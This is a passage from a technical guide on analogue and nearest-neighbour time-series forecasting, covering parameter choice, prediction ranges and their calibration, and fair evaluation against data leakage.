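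Most of this computing is unnecessary because the published program recalculates and re-sorts all the distances for each k, when one sorted list is enough to produce the forecasts for every k from 1 to 10. Reusing that list would cut the number of searches by 90% without discarding any candidates, whereas the fast scheme made some of the retail forecasts much worse.

The best settings also change erratically with the forecast length. For milk production, the best window is eight months for an eight-month forecast, four months for a nine-month forecast and 15 months for a ten-month forecast. There is no obvious reason why the useful amount of history should change like this. With only 13 to 16 test periods, one or two unusual periods can determine which setting has the lowest error. For the eight-month forecast, the window selected with the fast scheme was 14 blocks, or more than nine years,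 but its error was only slightly lower than that of the full scheme's eight-month window (2.46% against 2.58%).

In 9 of the 20 cases across both series, the full scheme selected ten matches, the maximum allowed. More than ten might have worked better in those cases.

### Choosing the number of matches

A forecast from one match includes all the noise in the values that followed it. Averaging more matches reduces the variance this noise causes, but adds bias because the added matches are less similar to the present.

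Platzer and colleagues provide a formula for how quickly the matches get worse. If the search covers N independent stretches with effective dimension D, the distance to the k-th closest match is roughly proportional to

(k/N)^(1/D)

With this formula, the earlier calculation for averaging several weeks extends to matches. Suppose that the values after each match contain independent noise with variance s², and that a match at distance r also adds a bias of c × r. In the worst case, the biases all point in the same direction. Using the distance of the farthest match for all of them gives

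expected squared error = s²(1 + 1/k) + c²(k/N)^(2/D)

For example, with 1,000 stretches, D = 2, s = 10 megawatts and c = 30 megawatts, the result is:

| Matches (k) | Noise part | Bias part | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 201 |
| 3 | 133 | 3 | 136 |
| 10 | 110 | 9 | 119 |
| 30 | 103 | 27 | 130 |
| 100 | 101 | 90 | 191 |

About ten matches are best, but anything from 5 to 20 would give almost the same error. Using one match or a hundred is much worse. The accuracy of the cash machine forecasts described earlier also improved a lot from one match to three, but changed little after five.

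A common rule sets k to the square root of the number of candidates. The formula shows when this is reasonable. With D = 2, the error is lowest at

k = (s/c) × √N

which equals the square root of N only if s and c happen to be equal. In the example, the rule would give 32 matches instead of 10 or 11. For other dimensions, the best k grows in proportion to N^(2/(D + 2)). With D = 6, this is the fourth root of N, so a record 16 times as long would justify only twice as many matches.

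The rule's result also depends heavily on what counts as a candidate. For three years of hourly data, with a 24-hour window and a 24-hour forecast, it gives k = 162 if every stretch is a candidate, 33 if the window must end at midnight, and 12 if the next day must also fall on the right weekday. The last figure is the most sensible, because stretches that start an hour apart are nearly identical and don't provide separate evidence. Platzer and colleagues estimate that their roughly 40,000 hours of wind data were equivalent to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent observations.

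They also argue for using fewer matches in low-dimensional systems. When D = 2, the fortieth match is twice as far away as the tenth, but when D = 13 it is only 11% farther. These distances are relative, though, and with 13 dimensions even the tenth match is far away, so an extra 11% may add as much bias as a doubling does in two dimensions.

**Averaging over several k.** The forecaster can average forecasts made with, say, 3, 5 and 7 matches instead of choosing one value of k. This is the same as a single forecast from seven matches, with weights of 22.5% for each of the three closest, 11.4% for each of the next two and 4.8% for each of the last two. Averaging over every k from 1 to some maximum gives exactly the rank weights that Tajmouati and colleagues use. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one choice of k, which is useful when the forecaster has thousands of series and can't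 tune each one. *R/forecasting.R*, the code behind the nearest-neighbour software of Martínez and colleagues, picks both k and the lags automatically if the user doesn't set them.

**Choosing a bandwidth.** In kernel methods, the bandwidth, h, controls how many matches influence the forecast, as k does in nearest-neighbour methods. A small bandwidth gives weight only to the closest matches, and a very large one produces the average of the whole record. The two approaches can be compared by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights. For k equal weights the result is k. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 2.6, so averaging three matches with those weights reduces the noise about as much as averaging 2.6 equally weighted ones.

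Dudek and Pełka used two starting points for the bandwidth. One is Scott's rule, which sets a separate bandwidth for each value in the window:

h = (standard deviation of that value) × N^(−1/(w + 4))

With 100 past windows of 12 months, the starting bandwidth is 0.75 standard deviations. With 1,000 windows it is still 0.65, so for long windows, ten times as much data narrows the search only a little. All 12 bandwidths were then multiplied by a common factor, so only one number had to be chosen. Values from 0.15 to 2 were tried and the best was kept. The other starting point is the median distance between all pairs of past windows, which was multiplied by factors from 0.02 to 1.

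Using a kernel or a fuzzy neighbourhood instead of choosing k brought little gain in accuracy. When the level was taken from the latest data, the average MAPE across 35 countries was 5.19% with k equally weighted matches, 4.99% with k matches weighted by distance and 5.00% with the kernel method based on Scott's rule. The fuzzy neighbourhood model, a similar method based on the median distance, reached 4.88%.

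Some forecasters set the bandwidth to the median distance of the k closest matches, so it widens for forecasts with few good matches. But Platzer and colleagues point out that forecasters must still choose k, because the median distance grows with k.

### How much history to search

A longer search span gives a closer best match, but how much closer depends on the effective dimension, D. To halve the distance, the forecaster needs 2^D times as many stretches, which is four times as many in two dimensions and 8,192 times as many in 13. Zhang and Gilpin confirmed this pattern in their simulated systems, where the error one step ahead fell as a power of the series length. The exponent was closely related to 1/D (a rank correlation of about 0.85).

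Old data are as useful as new data in a simulated system with fixed rules, but less useful in a series that changes over time. If the series had not changed, doubling the search span from three years to six would bring the closest match about 21% nearer with D = 3 and 5% nearer with D = 13. But the Polish daily curves drifted by almost 10% a year, and at that rate the extra three years would contain few of the best matches.

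A search by distance partly corrects for this, since it doesn't select old days with different curves. It can still select an old day whose curve matches but whose following day would look different now. For example, shops that have started opening on Sundays may change Sunday's demand without changing Saturday's.

The forecaster can limit the search to recent years or reduce the weights of older matches. Dudek and Pełka suggest reducing the weights as an extension of their method. One way is to multiply each weight by 0.5^(age/a), where a is the age at which a match keeps half its weight. With a = 2 years, a one-year-old match keeps 71% of its weight and a four-year-old match keeps 25%. Unlike a cut-off, this lets an old match contribute when nothing recent is similar, as in a rare cold spell. If the series has a yearly cycle, the search should cover at least two or three years, or there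 will be almost no candidates from the same season.

In a smooth hourly series, the closest match to the last 24 hours is often the 24 hours that ended one hour earlier. The value that followed that match is the latest value, so a forecast one hour ahead just repeats it. Zhang and Gilpin therefore leave the latest stretches out of the search. Platzer and colleagues exclude everything within a day and a half of the present. When several matches are close together in time, they also keep only one, because otherwise ten matches might come from just two or three days.

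### A procedure for hourly data

Suppose that a utility has three years of hourly demand and forecasts each day at midnight. It can choose w and k as follows:

1. Keep only windows that end at midnight and whose next day is the same weekday as the target. Leave out holidays, and adjust each window for level and spread.
2. Try windows of 24, 48, 72 and 168 hours, with k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and all candidates.
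3. Forecast every day of the third year, using only data from before that day.
4. For each day and each window length, sort the candidates by distance once, and use the sorted list to make the forecasts for all seven values of k.
5. Average the errors over the year for each of the 28 combinations.

This takes 365 × 4 = 1,460 searches, each over about 100 to 150 candidates, which a laptop can do quickly. If the record is much larger, the utility can test every fifth day instead, which still covers every day of the week, whereas testing every seventh day would cover only one. A full year of tests matters because the best setting for winter may do badly in summer.

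When k equals the number of candidates, the forecast is the average of every past day of that weekday, adjusted to the current level. If a forecast from the ten best matches is no more accurate than this average, the search is not improving the forecast and the utility can use the average instead.

The utility can then look at how the error changes with k:

| Error curve | Likely reason | What to do |
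|---|---|---|
| Falls at first, then stays nearly flat | Any k in the flat part gives enough averaging | Choose a value in the middle of the flat part |
| Jumps up and down between neighbouring values of k | There are too few test days, or a few unusual days dominate | Test more days and look at the largest errors |
| Lowest at k = 1 | The data contain very little noise, or the match overlaps the present | Check the dates of the matches |
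| Still falling at the largest k | The matches are hardly better than other days | Compare with the plain average, or change the window |

A small difference in error is little reason to prefer one setting over another. The utility can calculate the difference between two settings' errors on each test day. Suppose these differences average 0.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 73 test days, the standard error of the average is 1.2/√73 = 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 365 days, the standard error is 0.06, but the difference is still only weak evidence because errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike.

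When two values of k are about equally accurate, the larger one is safer because a single odd day has less influence on the forecast. A shorter window is more practical than a longer one of about the same accuracy, because unusual demand drops out of it sooner. After a public holiday, a 168-hour window contains the holiday's unusual demand for a week and may match poorly throughout, while a 24-hour window contains it for only one day.

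## Forecasting a range from several matches

The values that followed the k closest matches give more than an average. Their spread also shows how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose that a utility wants to forecast demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow. After adjustment to the current level, the ten closest matches were followed by these values, in megawatts and in order of size:

478, 485, 491, 494, 498, 502, 507, 511, 520, 546

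The median is 500 megawatts. Two of the ten values are above 515, so the estimated chance that demand will exceed 515 megawatts is 20%. If the matches have unequal weights, the utility adds up the weights of the values above 515 instead of counting those values.

The utility can drop the lowest and highest values to get a range of 485 to 520. If tomorrow's demand comes from the same distribution as the ten values, it is equally likely to fall into any of 11 positions: below them all, between any two neighbours, or above them all. Seven of these positions lie between 485 and 520, so this range should contain tomorrow's demand 7/11 of the time, or 64%, even though it contains 80% of the ten values. The full range from 478 to 546 should contain it 9/11 of the time, or 82%.

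To get a range for the day's total demand, the utility should add up the 24 hours that followed each of the ten matches and sort the ten totals. Adding up the hourly ranges doesn't work, because demand is unlikely to be at its upper limit in all 24 hours.

### Scoring a range

The simplest test is *coverage*, the share of past forecasts whose range contained the actual value. An 80% range should contain it on about 80 of 100 test days. Even if the days are independent, the standard error of that count is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 days, so a count of 74 is only weak evidence of a fault. Coverage doesn't measure width, so a forecaster could reach 80% by giving an enormous range on four days out of five and a range that misses the actual value on the fifth.

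The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the share of the forecast values that are at or below x, and let y be the actual value. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. For k equally weighted values, this equals the mean distance between the values and y, minus half the mean distance between two of the values (counting all k² pairs, including each value with itself). If demand turns out to be 515, the first part is 19 megawatts and the second is 10, so the CRPS is 9. For a single-value forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error, which would be 15 for the median of 500.

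The next table shows what happens to the score if the utility squeezes or stretches the ten values around their median. Lower is better.

| Spread of the ten values | CRPS if demand is 515 | CRPS if demand is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Unchanged | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Twice as wide | 10.4 | 8.0 |

One day's score is weak evidence of whether a range is too narrow, because the narrowest forecast always scores best when demand falls in the middle. But if stretching the values lowers the average CRPS over many days, the original ranges were too narrow. With few matches, the formula slightly favours narrow ranges. Dividing the sum of the pairwise distances by k(k − 1) instead of k² removes this bias.

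### The analogue ensemble

Meteorologists use matches to turn a single weather forecast into a distribution. *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble* (Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method called the *analogue ensemble*, which compares the latest forecast from a numerical weather model with the same model's earlier forecasts for the same place and the same number of hours ahead. The ensemble consists of the weather that stations observed on the matched occasions. If the model tends to predict 8 metres per second when the wind speed is 6, the observations matched to a forecast of 8 will cluster around 6, so the method also corrects the model's systematic errors.

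The distance covers several predictors, such as wind speed and temperature, over a few time steps on either side of the target time t:

distance = Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ) × √( Σⱼ (Fᵢ(t + j) − Aᵢ(t′ + j))² )

F is the current forecast, A is the earlier forecast for time t′, σᵢ is the standard deviation of predictor i, and wᵢ is its weight. Dividing by σᵢ makes degrees and metres per second comparable. Suppose the current forecast for three successive hours has winds of 8, 9 and 10 metres per second and an earlier one had 7, 9 and 11. The square root of the sum of squared differences is 1.41, and with a standard deviation of 3 the wind contributes 0.47. If the temperatures differ by 4 degrees in each hour and their standard deviation is 8, temperature contributes 0.87. With equal weights of 1, temperature therefore adds nearly twice as much to the distance as wind. With weights of 0.8 for wind and 0.2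 for temperature, wind contributes 0.38 and temperature 0.17, which makes more sense for a wind forecast.

The forecaster can choose the predictor weights by trial. *Predictor-weighting strategies for probabilistic wind power forecasting with an analog ensemble* uses a brute-force search to find the combination with the lowest CRPS. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 286 combinations for four predictors and 3,003 for six.

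An earlier version of the method, described in UCAR's *Analog Kalman Filter (AnKF)*, produced a single value by taking a weighted average of the observations from the ten best matches. The 2013 version kept the observations separate. Delle Monache and colleagues tested it on wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 American stations, over 100 days from April to July 2011. They had only 12 to 15 months of earlier forecasts to search. They found that the probabilities were reliable and at least as skilful as those from two regression methods, one of which used a 21-member ensemble of weather model runs. The test did not cover winter, when the errors may behave differently.

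### Tests on the solar wind

The solar wind is a stream of charged particles from the Sun that can disturb satellites and power grids. Fast and slow streams tend to return after about 27 days, the time the Sun takes to rotate once as seen from Earth, so copying the values from one rotation earlier is a seasonal naive forecast.

Owens, Riley and Horbury (2017), in *Probabilistic Solar Wind and Geomagnetic Forecasting Using an Analogue Ensemble*, searched about 60 years of hourly spacecraft data for matches, without using a weather model. In one example, from 11 June 2003, the solar wind was slowing from about 600 kilometres per second. The median of ten matches also fell over the next 24 hours, while the persistence forecast stayed at 600 and climatology, the long-run average, was 433.

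They chose the settings using data from the first half of 2003. Using 100 matches generally worked best, with windows of 6 to 12 hours. The table gives the root mean squared error over the next 24 hours in that period.

| Quantity | Median of matches | Persistence | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/s) | 61.6 | 63.2 | 190 |
| Density (particles per cm³) | 2.79 | 4.22 | 3.49 |
| Magnetic field along the direction of solar rotation (nT) | 3.42 | 4.19 | 4.50 |

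The result for speed depended on matching density as well. Matching on speed alone gave an error of 64.8, worse than persistence. These figures make the matches look more accurate than they are because the settings were tuned on the same months, but a run over 19 years gave similar results. Persistence was better for speed in the first five hours and for density in the first three, and after that the median of the matches had the lower error.

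Owens and colleagues also tested how valuable the probabilities would be to a satellite operator. If switching to safe mode costs C and a failure costs L, the operator should switch when the chance of dangerous conditions exceeds C/L. If C/L is 0.1, the operator should switch when more than 10 of the 100 matches were followed by such conditions. For forecasts of speed a day ahead, acting on the matches was worth more than acting on persistence at every cost ratio and threshold tried. For density, persistence was worth more at the highest threshold, which only a tenth of values exceed.

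Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, also compared the matches with recurrence after one solar rotation. They used measurements taken every 24 seconds from 2004 to 2009, and forecast from 200 starting times by averaging 30 matches to the last 192 seconds. For solar wind speed, the matches did best in 4.4-day forecasts, beating persistence and climatology from 66% of the starting times for each. Their median error, scaled by the size of the actual values, was 0.152, against 0.199 for recurrence. Shorter forecasts were about as good as persistence, and much longer ones drifted towards climatology.

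Recurrence can still be more accurate over a long horizon. In a case from October 2004, the average of 500 matches had a scaled error of 0.036 over the first day, compared with 0.107 for recurrence. Over 42 days, the error was 0.309 for the average and 0.249 for recurrence.

Both studies allowed matches from before and after the forecast date. In the 2025 study, most of the record lay after the starting times. A real forecaster would have had fewer matches to choose from, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Neither study measured coverage.

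### Drawing matches at random to simulate whole paths

An average of many matches is smoother than any real series. Simon and colleagues restored the lost fluctuations by adjusting the averaged forecast so that its fluctuations at each frequency were as strong as is typical in the individual matches. This slightly increased the error. However, someone sizing a battery or a reservoir needs many realistic paths, more than the ten that ten matches would provide.

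The *nearest-neighbour bootstrap* of Lall and Sharma (1996), in *A nearest neighbor bootstrap for resampling hydrologic time series*, can supply any number:

1. Find the k closest matches to the latest values.
2. Draw one of them at random, giving the match in position j the probability (1/j) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k).
3. Add the value that followed it to the end of the series.
4. Move the matching window forward to include the new value, and repeat until the path reaches the horizon.
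5. Return to the observed data and start the next path.

With k = 3, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. An analogue ensemble follows each match to the end of the horizon, whereas the bootstrap can switch to a different part of the record at every step. The bootstrap can therefore produce seven very cold days in a row even if the record never had more than four. It may also break up long cold spells, because a short window doesn't show how long the cold has already lasted.

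Yiou and Déandréis (2019), in *Stochastic ensemble climate forecast with an analogue model*, used a similar method for European weather. They randomly drew one of the 20 past days whose air pressure maps best matched the current day's, favouring close calendar dates. They then moved to the day after that match and drew again. They built 100 paths this way from each starting date between 1970 and 2010 and averaged each path over 5 to 80 days. For an index of the North Atlantic pressure pattern that steers Europe's westerly winds, the CRPS was about 45% lower than for a persistence forecast with random noise added.

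The comparison with climatology is less convincing. Yiou and Déandréis also ran a simple autoregressive model. At 80 days, its median had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual index, but its CRPS was 23% lower than that of climatology. A model with almost no information about the outcome shouldn't beat a well-made climatological forecast by that much, so their climatological forecast was probably too easy to beat. They put the limit of useful forecasts at 40 days.

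### Why the ranges are often too narrow

Ten matches are too few for a 90% range. The range from the lowest to the highest of the values from k matches has an expected coverage of (k − 1)/(k + 1), so a 90% range needs at least 19 matches, a 95% range 39 and a 99% range 199. The average may forecast best with only about ten matches, so a forecaster can use a small k for the central forecast and a larger one for the range.

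Even a very large k cannot produce a value that is not in the record. In *Resampling Methods that Generate Time Series Data*, Wang and Kimbrough (2025) simulated 1,000 versions of a year of hourly solar and wind output on PJM, a large American power grid. The highest simulated values were 2,922.5 megawatts for solar and 8,990 for wind, the same as the highest observed values. Some simulations also had solar power at night because their short windows did not include the time of day.

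Those simulations also varied far too little to serve as a forecast range for another year, although Wang and Kimbrough intended them for testing energy models, not prediction. With 20 matches per draw, mean wind output in the 1,000 simulated years ranged from 3,165 to 3,186 megawatts, a spread of 0.7%, and was always below the observed mean of 3,187. Their version always searches for matches to the observed window, even when the simulated path has moved away from it, and counts that window as its own best match. It therefore has a 28% chance of drawing the observed value at every hour.

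Prairie, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2006), in *Modified K-NN Model for Stochastic Streamflow Simulation*, simulate values that can fall outside the recorded range. They fit a smooth curve to predict the next value, then add a randomly drawn error from a similar past occasion. If the curve gives 540 megawatts and the drawn error is +20, the simulated value is 560, even if demand has never exceeded 550. Adjusting matches to the current level can also produce forecasts outside that range. The software guide *knn bootstrap* recommends at least 20 years of monthly data for the plain method, to avoid reusing the same few matches.

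Overlap between matches is harder to notice. If ten matches in hourly data come from only three days, their full range behaves like a range from three values, and its coverage is 2/4 = 50% instead of 82%. In the October 2004 example from Simon and colleagues, most of the 500 matches were a closer match shifted slightly in time. At one measurement every 24 seconds, 500 consecutive starting times span only 3.3 hours. Keeping only one match from each overlapping group prevents this, though the matches that replace the dropped ones will be less similar.

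The utility can find these faults by recording which of the 11 positions the actual value took on each test day. Over 220 days, each position should occur about 20 times. If demand was below all ten values on 45 days and above them all on 50, the full range covered only 125 of the 220 days, or 57%, and the spread is too small. If demand was instead above all ten values on 85 of those 95 days, the more likely fault is an outdated level.

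### Correcting the coverage

*Conformal correction* uses past misses to widen or narrow a range, whatever caused the misses. For each past test day, the forecaster calculates

score = the larger of (lower limit − actual value) and (actual value − upper limit)

The score is positive if the value fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. For 80% coverage, the forecaster sorts the scores of n past days from smallest to largest, takes the one in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, and moves both limits outwards by that amount. With 99 past days, this is the 80th smallest score. If that score is 9 megawatts, the range of 485 to 520 becomes 476 to 529. If it is negative, the range shrinks.

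If tomorrow is no different in kind from the 99 past days, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the 80th smallest past score. When it is, the corrected range contains tomorrow's value. The 80% chance holds even if the matches overlap or are poor, although poor matches make the corrected range wide.

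Electricity demand doesn't fully meet the condition, since winter errors may be larger than summer ones. A correction learned in summer would be too small in January. The forecaster can use scores from the same season, or update the correction after every forecast. For 80% coverage, the forecaster might widen the range by 4 megawatts on each side when demand falls outside it, and narrow it by 1 when demand falls inside. These changes cancel out only when demand falls outside the range one time in five, so long-run coverage settles near 80% even as conditions change.

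A range can have the correct average coverage and still miss often on certain kinds of day. One that covers 83% of ordinary days and 20% of holidays may average about 80% over the year, so the forecaster should also count misses separately for holidays, cold spells and other days when an error would be expensive. Forecasts for different horizons also need separate corrections, because a margin learned from hour-ahead forecasts will usually be too small for day-ahead ones.

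## Checking that a series suits the method and testing it fairly

Before making any forecasts, a forecaster can check whether the series repeats strongly enough to be worth copying. The simplest check is the autocorrelation at the daily, weekly and yearly lags. If the mean and variance of the series stay constant, the expected squared error of copying the value from d steps earlier is

2s²(1 − r(d))

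where s² is the variance and r(d) is the autocorrelation at lag d. Always forecasting the long-run mean has an expected squared error of s², so copying does better only if r(d) is above 0.5. If hourly demand has an autocorrelation of 0.85 at lag 24 and 0.92 at lag 168, the daily copy's error is 0.30s² and the weekly copy's is 0.16s².

Statistical significance is not a useful guide here, because Dudek found significant autocorrelation in Polish demand at every lag he tested.

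### Measuring the strength of a cycle

A *periodogram* divides the variation of a series among waves of different periods. For n values y(t), after subtracting a straight-line trend, the calculation for period p is

a = (2/n) × sum of y(t) × cos(2πt/p)

b = (2/n) × sum of y(t) × sin(2πt/p)

share of the variance = (a² + b²) / (2s²)

The period with the largest share is the *dominant period*, and its share is the *spectral concentration*.

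For example, suppose that demand measured every six hours for two days differs from its trend by 0, 3, −4, −3, 4, 3, −4 and 1 megawatts. For a period of four steps, or one day, the cosines are 0, −1, 0, 1 and so on, and the sines are 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. This gives

a = (2/8) × (−3 − 3 − 3 + 1) = −2

b = (2/8) × (0 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 3

The squares of the eight values add up to 76, so the variance is 76/8 = 9.5. The share for the one-day period is (4 + 9)/(2 × 9.5) = 0.68. The next largest share is 0.18, at 16 hours, so the dominant period is one day and the concentration is 0.68. A real check needs many more cycles. The record should also contain a whole number of cycles, because otherwise part of the daily variation shows up at neighbouring periods.

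Cakiroglu and colleagues calculated the concentration for seven data sets that researchers often use to compare forecasting models. Each data set contains several series, and the table gives typical values.

| Data set | Time step | Dominant period | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (ECL) | 1 hour | 24 steps | 0.602 |
| Road traffic | 1 hour | 24 steps | 0.310 |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 144 steps | 0.198 |
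| Transformer 1 (ETTm1) | 15 minutes | 96 steps | 0.160 |
| Transformer 1 (ETTh1) | 1 hour | 24 steps | 0.136 |
| Transformer 2 (ETTm2) | 15 minutes | 96 steps | 0.089 |
| Transformer 2 (ETTh2) | 1 hour | 960 steps | 0.082 |

The dominant period of ETTh2 is 40 days, which matches no calendar cycle and comes from a slow trend. When Cakiroglu and colleagues ignored periods above 504 steps, the typical period fell to 24 steps. In the weather data, the dominant periods of the individual series range from 144 to 922 steps, so no single lag suits them all. Copying failed on the weather data and on both versions of transformer 2.

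The concentration depends on which periods the calculation includes. In the Polish data, the yearly wave accounts for 43% of the variance and the daily wave for 16%. Cakiroglu and colleagues consider only periods of up to 1,024 steps, which excludes the yearly cycle in hourly data. Without the yearly wave, the daily wave would account for at least 0.16/0.57 = 28% of the remaining variance in the Polish data.

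Measuring a single wave also understates how much of the series a copy can reproduce. Polish demand has two peaks a day, which add a 12-hour wave with 5% of the variance. The weekly wave adds 6% and the half-weekly wave adds 4%. A copy of last week reproduces all of these and most of the yearly wave, because the season changes little in a week.

### Trend and length of record

The augmented Dickey–Fuller test checks whether a series tends to return to a stable level. It fits a regression that predicts each change from the previous value and a few recent changes. If high values tend to be followed by falls and low values by rises, the weight on the previous value is negative. A small p-value is evidence that the series tends to return to a stable level. Cakiroglu and colleagues report an average p-value of 0.04 for weekly influenza counts and 0.36 for daily exchange rates. For hourly demand,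 testing daily or weekly means is safer, because the regular rise and fall within each day can hide a wandering level.

When the level of a series wanders, past patterns can still be copied if they are adjusted to the current level, unless the series has no other structure. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out that the best forecast of a pure random walk is its latest value, and that any method that beats this forecast does so by luck. They describe stock prices, wind speed and wind power as close to random walks.

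The forecaster should also count the full cycles on record. Three years of hourly data contain 1,096 daily cycles and 156 weekly ones, but only three yearly ones. The yearly wave is the largest in the Polish data but has the least evidence behind it. Setting aside one year for testing leaves only two to search, which is hardly enough to distinguish a yearly cycle from a coincidence.

### Testing the similarity assumption

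Even when a series has a strong cycle, similar days may not have similar continuations. To test whether they do, Dudek calculates two distances for every pair of days: the distance between their patterns and the distance between the patterns of the days that followed. He then sorts each set of distances into eight equal-sized groups, from closest to farthest, and counts the pairs in each cell of an 8 × 8 table.

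If the two distances were unrelated, every cell would hold about the same number of pairs. The chi-squared statistic measures the departure from this:

χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

A version with two groups and 100 pairs is easier to follow:

| | Next days similar | Next days different |
|---|---|---|
| Days similar | 35 | 15 |
| Days different | 15 | 35 |

The expected count is 25 in every cell, so χ² = 4 × 10²/25 = 16. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value for a table of this size, so the relationship is significant. Cramér's V converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing χ² by the number of pairs times one less than the number of groups and taking the square root. Here V = √(16/100) = 0.4.

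For Dudek's larger table, the critical value is 66.34. For standardised Polish days, χ² was about 1.04 million, mostly because there are so many pairs. The 1,096 days form about 1.2 million pairs if each is counted in both directions. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but every day appears in more than 2,000 of them. With so many pairs, even a V of 0.003 would be significant, so the size of V, which was 0.35, is more informative than the significance.

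The test can't show that a search will beat the calendar either. Two January Mondays have similar curves and are both followed by January Tuesdays, which is enough to produce a high V. It is also a poor way to choose between methods of storing the days, and so are the correlations given earlier:

| Pattern | Cramér's V | Correlation of distances | MAPE of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.92% |
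| Divided by the day's mean | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.90% |
| Divided by the same hour a day earlier | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.98% |

The correlations differ widely, but the forecasts from five matches are almost equally accurate. A low V would be a good reason to abandon the method, but a high V is only a reason to test its forecasts properly.

Two of Dudek's other checks help explain poor forecasts. The first compares the day that followed the closest match with the best day the search could have chosen in hindsight. When matches could fall on any weekday, the chosen day's pattern was on average about four times as far from the actual pattern as the best day's was. Requiring the same weekday reduced this to 2.8 times. The second is the ratio of the next day's mean demand to the current day's. For days matched to a Friday, this ratio averaged 0.978 when matches could fall on any weekday and 0.927 when they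 had to be Fridays. The forecast for Saturday would therefore be about 5% too high if matches weren't restricted to Fridays.

### Setting up the forecasting test

The utility in the earlier example used its third year of data to choose the window and the number of matches from 28 combinations. It can't report the lowest of those 28 errors as the method's accuracy, because the winner may have been lucky in that year. It needs a fourth year that has played no part in any choice:

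1. Choose the error measure, the competitors and the horizons before looking at the fourth year.
2. Tune every method on the first three years only.
3. Forecast the first day of the fourth year with each method, using only data available at that time.
4. Add the actual values for that day to the record, move forward one day and repeat until the end of the year.
5. Compare the errors separately for each horizon.

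A forecast's *origin* is the moment it is made, and this procedure is a *rolling-origin* test. A fixed-origin test makes only one forecast, from the end of the training data. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a change in level can make a poor model look better than a suitable one in such a test. A single origin in mid-December would mainly test how well each method handles Christmas.

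As the origin moves forward, the forecaster can keep all the old data or drop the oldest day each time, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the search span. A matching method can use each new day immediately, but a neural network needs retraining to learn from it, so a fair report states how often each competing method was retrained.

With a short record, a forecaster may prefer *cross-validation*, which holds back each part of the record in turn and forecasts it from all the rest, including later data. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, this can work for models that use only a fixed number of past values, if the series is stable and the model's errors show no pattern. Dudek's MAPEs of about 1.9% come from such a test, in which a day in 2002 could match days in 2004. Because the Polish curves drift from year to year, errors in real use would probably be somewhat higher.

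Every method also needs the same information at the same time. If one method uses the whole of Tuesday's data to forecast Wednesday, it can't run before midnight, which gives it an unfair advantage over a method that runs at 2 p.m. The methods need equal tuning effort too. PatchTST, a neural network that reads its input in blocks, normally uses blocks of 16 values, which don't fit into a lookback of 12. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore retuned it and a second network for that lookback, which reduced their errors by 3% to 32%.

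Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, likewise calls for reasonable alternatives and criteria set in advance. Even a well-designed test becomes less reliable if the forecaster changes the method after seeing its test errors and then tests it again on the same year, because the results can improve without the method getting any better. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion and recommends getting fresh test data once it has happened.

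### Checking whether the difference exceeds chance

The earlier comparison of two settings averaged the daily differences between their errors. The Diebold–Mariano test does the same for two methods' absolute or squared errors, but also allows for runs of days that favour the same method. If n is the number of dates, c₀ is the variance of these differences and c₁, c₂ and so on are their covariances one, two and more days apart, the statistic is

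DM = (mean difference) / √((c₀ + 2c₁ + 2c₂ + …) / n)

If the methods are equally accurate, DM falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose method A's error is 0.15 percentage points lower on average over 365 days, with c₀ = 1.44, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.2. Ignoring the covariances gives a test statistic of 0.15/√(1.44/365) = 2.4, which looks significant, but including them reduces it to 0.15/√(2.84/365) = 1.7, which does not.

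If the forecaster compares a new method with ten rivals, one result may well be significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by ten and require a p-value below 0.5%.

Repeating a test on the same data adds less evidence than it seems to. On each data set, Cakiroglu and colleagues compared a copy with 36 network runs (six networks, three random starts and two horizons), and some of the p-values were below 10⁻⁸. Because these runs all share one test period, the p-values show that retraining the networks would hardly change the result, but not that the result would hold in another year.

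### Using future data by mistake

As mentioned earlier, the shorthand y(t + h − L) for a seasonal copy uses future values whenever h is greater than L. With L = 24 and h = 30, it gives y(t + 6), which is still six hours in the future when the forecast is made. The correct value is

y(t − 24 + 1 + (29 mod 24)) = y(t − 18)

which is 48 hours before the target. For a forecast of 336 hours with L = 24, the faulty formula takes 312 of its 336 values, or 93%, from the period it is supposed to predict. On ETTh2, this made the copy's MSE 15% lower than that of the neural networks, when the correct copy's was 6% higher. Cakiroglu and colleagues discovered the mistake when their program kept choosing a lag of two steps for every smooth series. A best lag that is far shorter than any plausible cycle is a useful warning sign.

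The same mistake can happen when a search includes overlapping stretches. Suppose the origin is midnight at the end of Tuesday and the program searches the whole record. The stretch that ends at 1 a.m. on Wednesday is almost identical to the matching window, and 23 of the 24 values after it are Wednesday's. Even a stretch that ends at noon on Tuesday is followed by 12 of Wednesday's values. The rule that a candidate needs H known values after it prevents this only if "known" means known at the origin.

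The same overlap can make neural networks appear more accurate. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that cutting a record into windows before dividing it into training and test data lowered the measured error of LSTM networks. The effect was larger with windows of 3 values than with windows of 10.

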